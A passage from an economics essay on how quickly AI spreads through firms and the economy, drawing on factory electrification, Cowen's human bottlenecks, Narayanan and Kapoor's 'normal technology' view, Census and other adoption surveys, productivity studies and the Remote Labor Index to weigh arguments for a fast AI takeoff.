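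Both sides could use AI persuasion, so its effects might largely cancel out. An AI company that secretly used its own product to win permission for data centres would also risk a scandal that made refusal more likely. Officials might be easier targets than voters because there are fewer of them and some can approve a project alone. But they also hear from lobbyists, lawyers and opponents. These experiments tested ordinary citizens, so the results don't measure how far a persuasive AI would sway a regulator who has to defend the decision in public.

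## Adoption by firms, professions and households

A government can allow a technology within days, but people may take years to use it well. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion. A firm that buys an AI system has to decide which work to give it and rearrange jobs around that work, and its staff have to learn when to trust the system. In medicine and law, someone must be liable for the system's mistakes, and courts and insurers settle such questions slowly. Some customers also prefer to deal with a person, however good the system is.

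Spending more can speed up only part of AI adoption. A firm that doubles its AI budget can have twice as many subscriptions tomorrow, but its managers won't know any sooner which departments to reorganise.

### How factories switched to electricity

In a 19th-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American factories replaced this system. Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. Most owners initially put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one.

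Cheaper power alone saved factories very little. Fuel was 0.5% to 3% of production costs, and electric motors that each drove a group of machines typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so the saving was at most 0.75% of costs. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and install overhead cranes where the drive shafts had been. Manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

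The table compares electricity's share of the power that drove machinery with the growth of output per hour in US manufacturing, calculated from Devine's figures.

| Period | Electricity's share at the end | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | About half | 1.1% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

Productivity growth did not rise while electricity went from almost nothing to about half of factory power. It was then much higher for a decade, and after that averaged 2.1% a year from 1929 to 1953.

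The delay was partly because power stations had to be built and owners already had working steam engines. But engineers also had to learn what electricity was good for. In the 1890s, most of them advised against giving small machines their own motors, because a factory would need five to seven times as much motor capacity. By 1904, most expected individual motors to become standard for nearly all large tools. Even then, old buildings stayed in use, and a shoe factory in Maine still used ceiling shafts in 1962.

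The timing fits the idea that reorganisation mattered more than the motor but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the loss of the original census records has made it hard to measure electricity's effect on individual factories. Steam was also slow to produce gains. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt's patent.

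AI should spread faster than electricity did, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, but firms have yet to reorganise their work around it.

### Cowen's human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI as a technology but expects its economic effects to be gradual. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients still depends on the pace of approvals. Slow adopters and employees who hate AI also delay its effects, even without legal barriers. Cost disease adds to the delay by increasing the share of the economy made up of government and other slow adopters.

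Cowen also compares teams of people and AIs to a basketball team, whose opponents can keep attacking its worst defender. People will soon be the weakest members of these mixed teams, so a smarter AI adds little.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) presents a keynote with the same estimate, in which growth rises from about 2% to 2.5%. At that rate, incomes in 2060 would be about 18% above the old trend, not far from the 13% in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario.

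History supports this caution, though less strongly for an AI that can do a worker's whole job. Conversable Economist points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of those inventions could do a whole job. The basketball comparison is also weaker for such an AI, because a team must keep five players on the floor, whereas a firm can often take people out of a process altogether. Cowen's argument is strongest where law, customers or abilities the AI lacks keep people in the process.

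### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four stages, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises it. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
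|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Language models | Researchers need feedback from real use |
| Development of a product | An AI code editor | It has to work reliably outside the laboratory |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn what it can do |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows the gap between the first two stages. The software company Epic found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Air traffic control shows how long the last stage can take. It still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

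In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may barely use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

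Narayanan and Kapoor's framework explains why delays occur better than it predicts how long they will last. They argue that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion, but it would remove some. A more capable sepsis tool could miss fewer cases, though it couldn't make dozens of agencies agree on a new air traffic system. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

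### AI as a skilled recruit

Binder thinks the comparison with earlier machines is misleading, because an AI that can do a person's whole job would enter the economy more like a skilled worker. A firm that hires an accountant provides a desk, a password and some instructions, but doesn't have to redesign the office.

Comparing an AI to a human recruit works best for jobs that people already do remotely. Even in those jobs, a recruit may need months to learn how a firm does things, since much of that knowledge is in colleagues' heads. An AI would have to learn it too, although every copy in the firm could then use it. A recruit who makes a mistake can lose a licence or be sued, while the law on an AI's mistakes is less settled.

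Binder adds that diffusion can only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is right for arguments about this century, but the length of the delay is crucial for arguments about the years just after such an AI arrives. If the economy doubled every two years after a five-year delay, it would still be almost six times as large ten years after the AI arrived. But a five-year delay would defeat an argument about the first three years, and a delay as long as electricity's would defeat nearly every argument about a fast takeoff.

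### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to almost nine in ten, because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau's survey has the most representative sample. It covers about 1.2 million employers and sends each one questions every 12 weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Only about 10% responded during the winter of 2025–26, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less likely than others to respond.

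Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Census figures from November 2025 to early October 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from the finance company Ramp, which leave out free tools. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares several of these measures and adds one from the consultancy McKinsey.

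| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people, over a third at very large organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

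The Census figure rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than 11 months. If it kept gaining points at that pace, it would reach half of all businesses around autumn 2029. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a higher average, 40.7%, for firms with at least 250 employees. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It changed the wording again in October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

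Firms' plans are a reasonable guide to their AI use over the next six months. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to use it six months later, slightly fewer than actually did. But firms can't plan for AI systems they haven't seen, so these forecasts are weak evidence about a takeoff.

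Use within firms is mostly shallow. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of firms with AI use it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Census answers from the same winter in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

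Surveys of individuals find wider use than surveys of firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at about 18%. Both figures can be right, since large firms employ more people and some employees use AI without their employer's involvement.

Professions can adopt AI widely without handing much of their judgement over to it. By October 2026, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than businesses in general. An American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that most doctors already used AI in some form, but this includes transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

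### Productivity so far

Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year, which is close to Cowen's guess for AI's effect on growth. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many may not know what it can do.

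Field studies find larger effects on single tasks than on whole jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the newest agents gained the most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, and their pay and hours hardly changed.

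People can also misjudge the gains. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. All three studies tested AI far weaker than today's, so their percentages are out of date. The Danish result still matters because it shows that office workers can save time without producing more.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something closer to Binder's recruit. It uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether an AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

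The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of US businesses using AI rose about 1.4-fold over nearly the same period. Capability can advance much faster than adoption. But we can't tell from the index how soon clients will hire AI. Each of its projects comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, while in many jobs the worker has to find out what the client wants. Even the best agent still fails on most projects, so a client who can't judge the work also needs someone to check it.

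National statistics don't yet show faster productivity growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. This counts against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy, but yearly productivity growth often moves by more than half a percentage point, so we can't tell Cowen's half a point from no effect. The figure is also weak evidence about the future, because productivity growth had not risen by 1909 either, when electricity drove a quarter of factory machinery, and it jumped ten years later.

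### Which takeoff arguments need customers

Of the takeoff arguments, forecasts of explosive GDP growth depend on the widest adoption. An AI that could run every hospital adds little to GDP until hospitals use it. An industrial explosion requires manufacturers, builders and mining companies to adopt AI and robots, but it could start before schools and households do.

The chip loop also depends on customers if their spending pays for expansion. The $500 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026 equals about 1% of what workers worldwide earn. If investment kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would reach a tenth of the world's pay in a little over four years. A few enthusiastic industries might support the current level, but the higher level would probably require AI to do a substantial share of all paid work. Investors could cover any shortfall in customer spending for a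 while if they expected it to catch up.

Software progress inside a few laboratories hardly needs outside customers, because each company uses its own tools and its staff want them. The rapid rise in AI-written code at Anthropic shows how quickly a willing organisation can adopt such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about feedback still applies to other skills. A laboratory can test a better training algorithm itself, but it needs hospitals to learn how a sepsis tool fails.

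Some harms don't require wide adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge in a 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before misusing AI.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI could install itself in existing workflows, using the same email, documents and software as the people around it. There are early signs of this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of this use therefore began without a decision by management. But installation still takes human work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as John Deere to help them use its models.

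An AI that fits into an old workflow might save as little as the motor that turned the old ceiling shaft, which cut costs by less than 1%. But this comparison probably understates what AI could do, because fuel was at most 3% of a factory's costs, while labour earns about 60% of all income. An AI that took over whole jobs could therefore save a great deal even if nobody redesigned the work.

There is better evidence that AI can reduce the training people need. In the customer-support study, agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as unaided agents with more than six months. Better design can also spare people from learning about the AI itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a reasoning model. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of free users using reasoning models each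 day had risen from under 1% to 7%. These examples concern individual skills and don't show that AI can teach managers to reorganise a company.

New firms could avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) argues that these firms could drive out slow adopters if the productivity gap between them becomes large enough. Surveys that count firms would then miss much of the change, because a few heavy users could make most of the sales.

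The evidence for this route is still thin. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms use AI more. This is consistent with the route, but those firms are led by people who use AI rather than run by AI. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Binder wrote in August 2026 that watching Claude run a small store was still like watching a child with a lemonade stand.

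Displacement takes time even when the new firms are better. AI-run firms that started with 1% of an industry's sales would need between five and six years to reach half if their share doubled every year, or about three and a half years if it tripled. Past competition has displaced firms much more slowly, since highly productive firms coexist with far less productive ones in the same industries. Customers also have to be free to switch. A new software company can take a rival's clients within months, but a town can't easily replace its hospital or its planning office, and many of Cowen's slow adopters are institutions of that kind.
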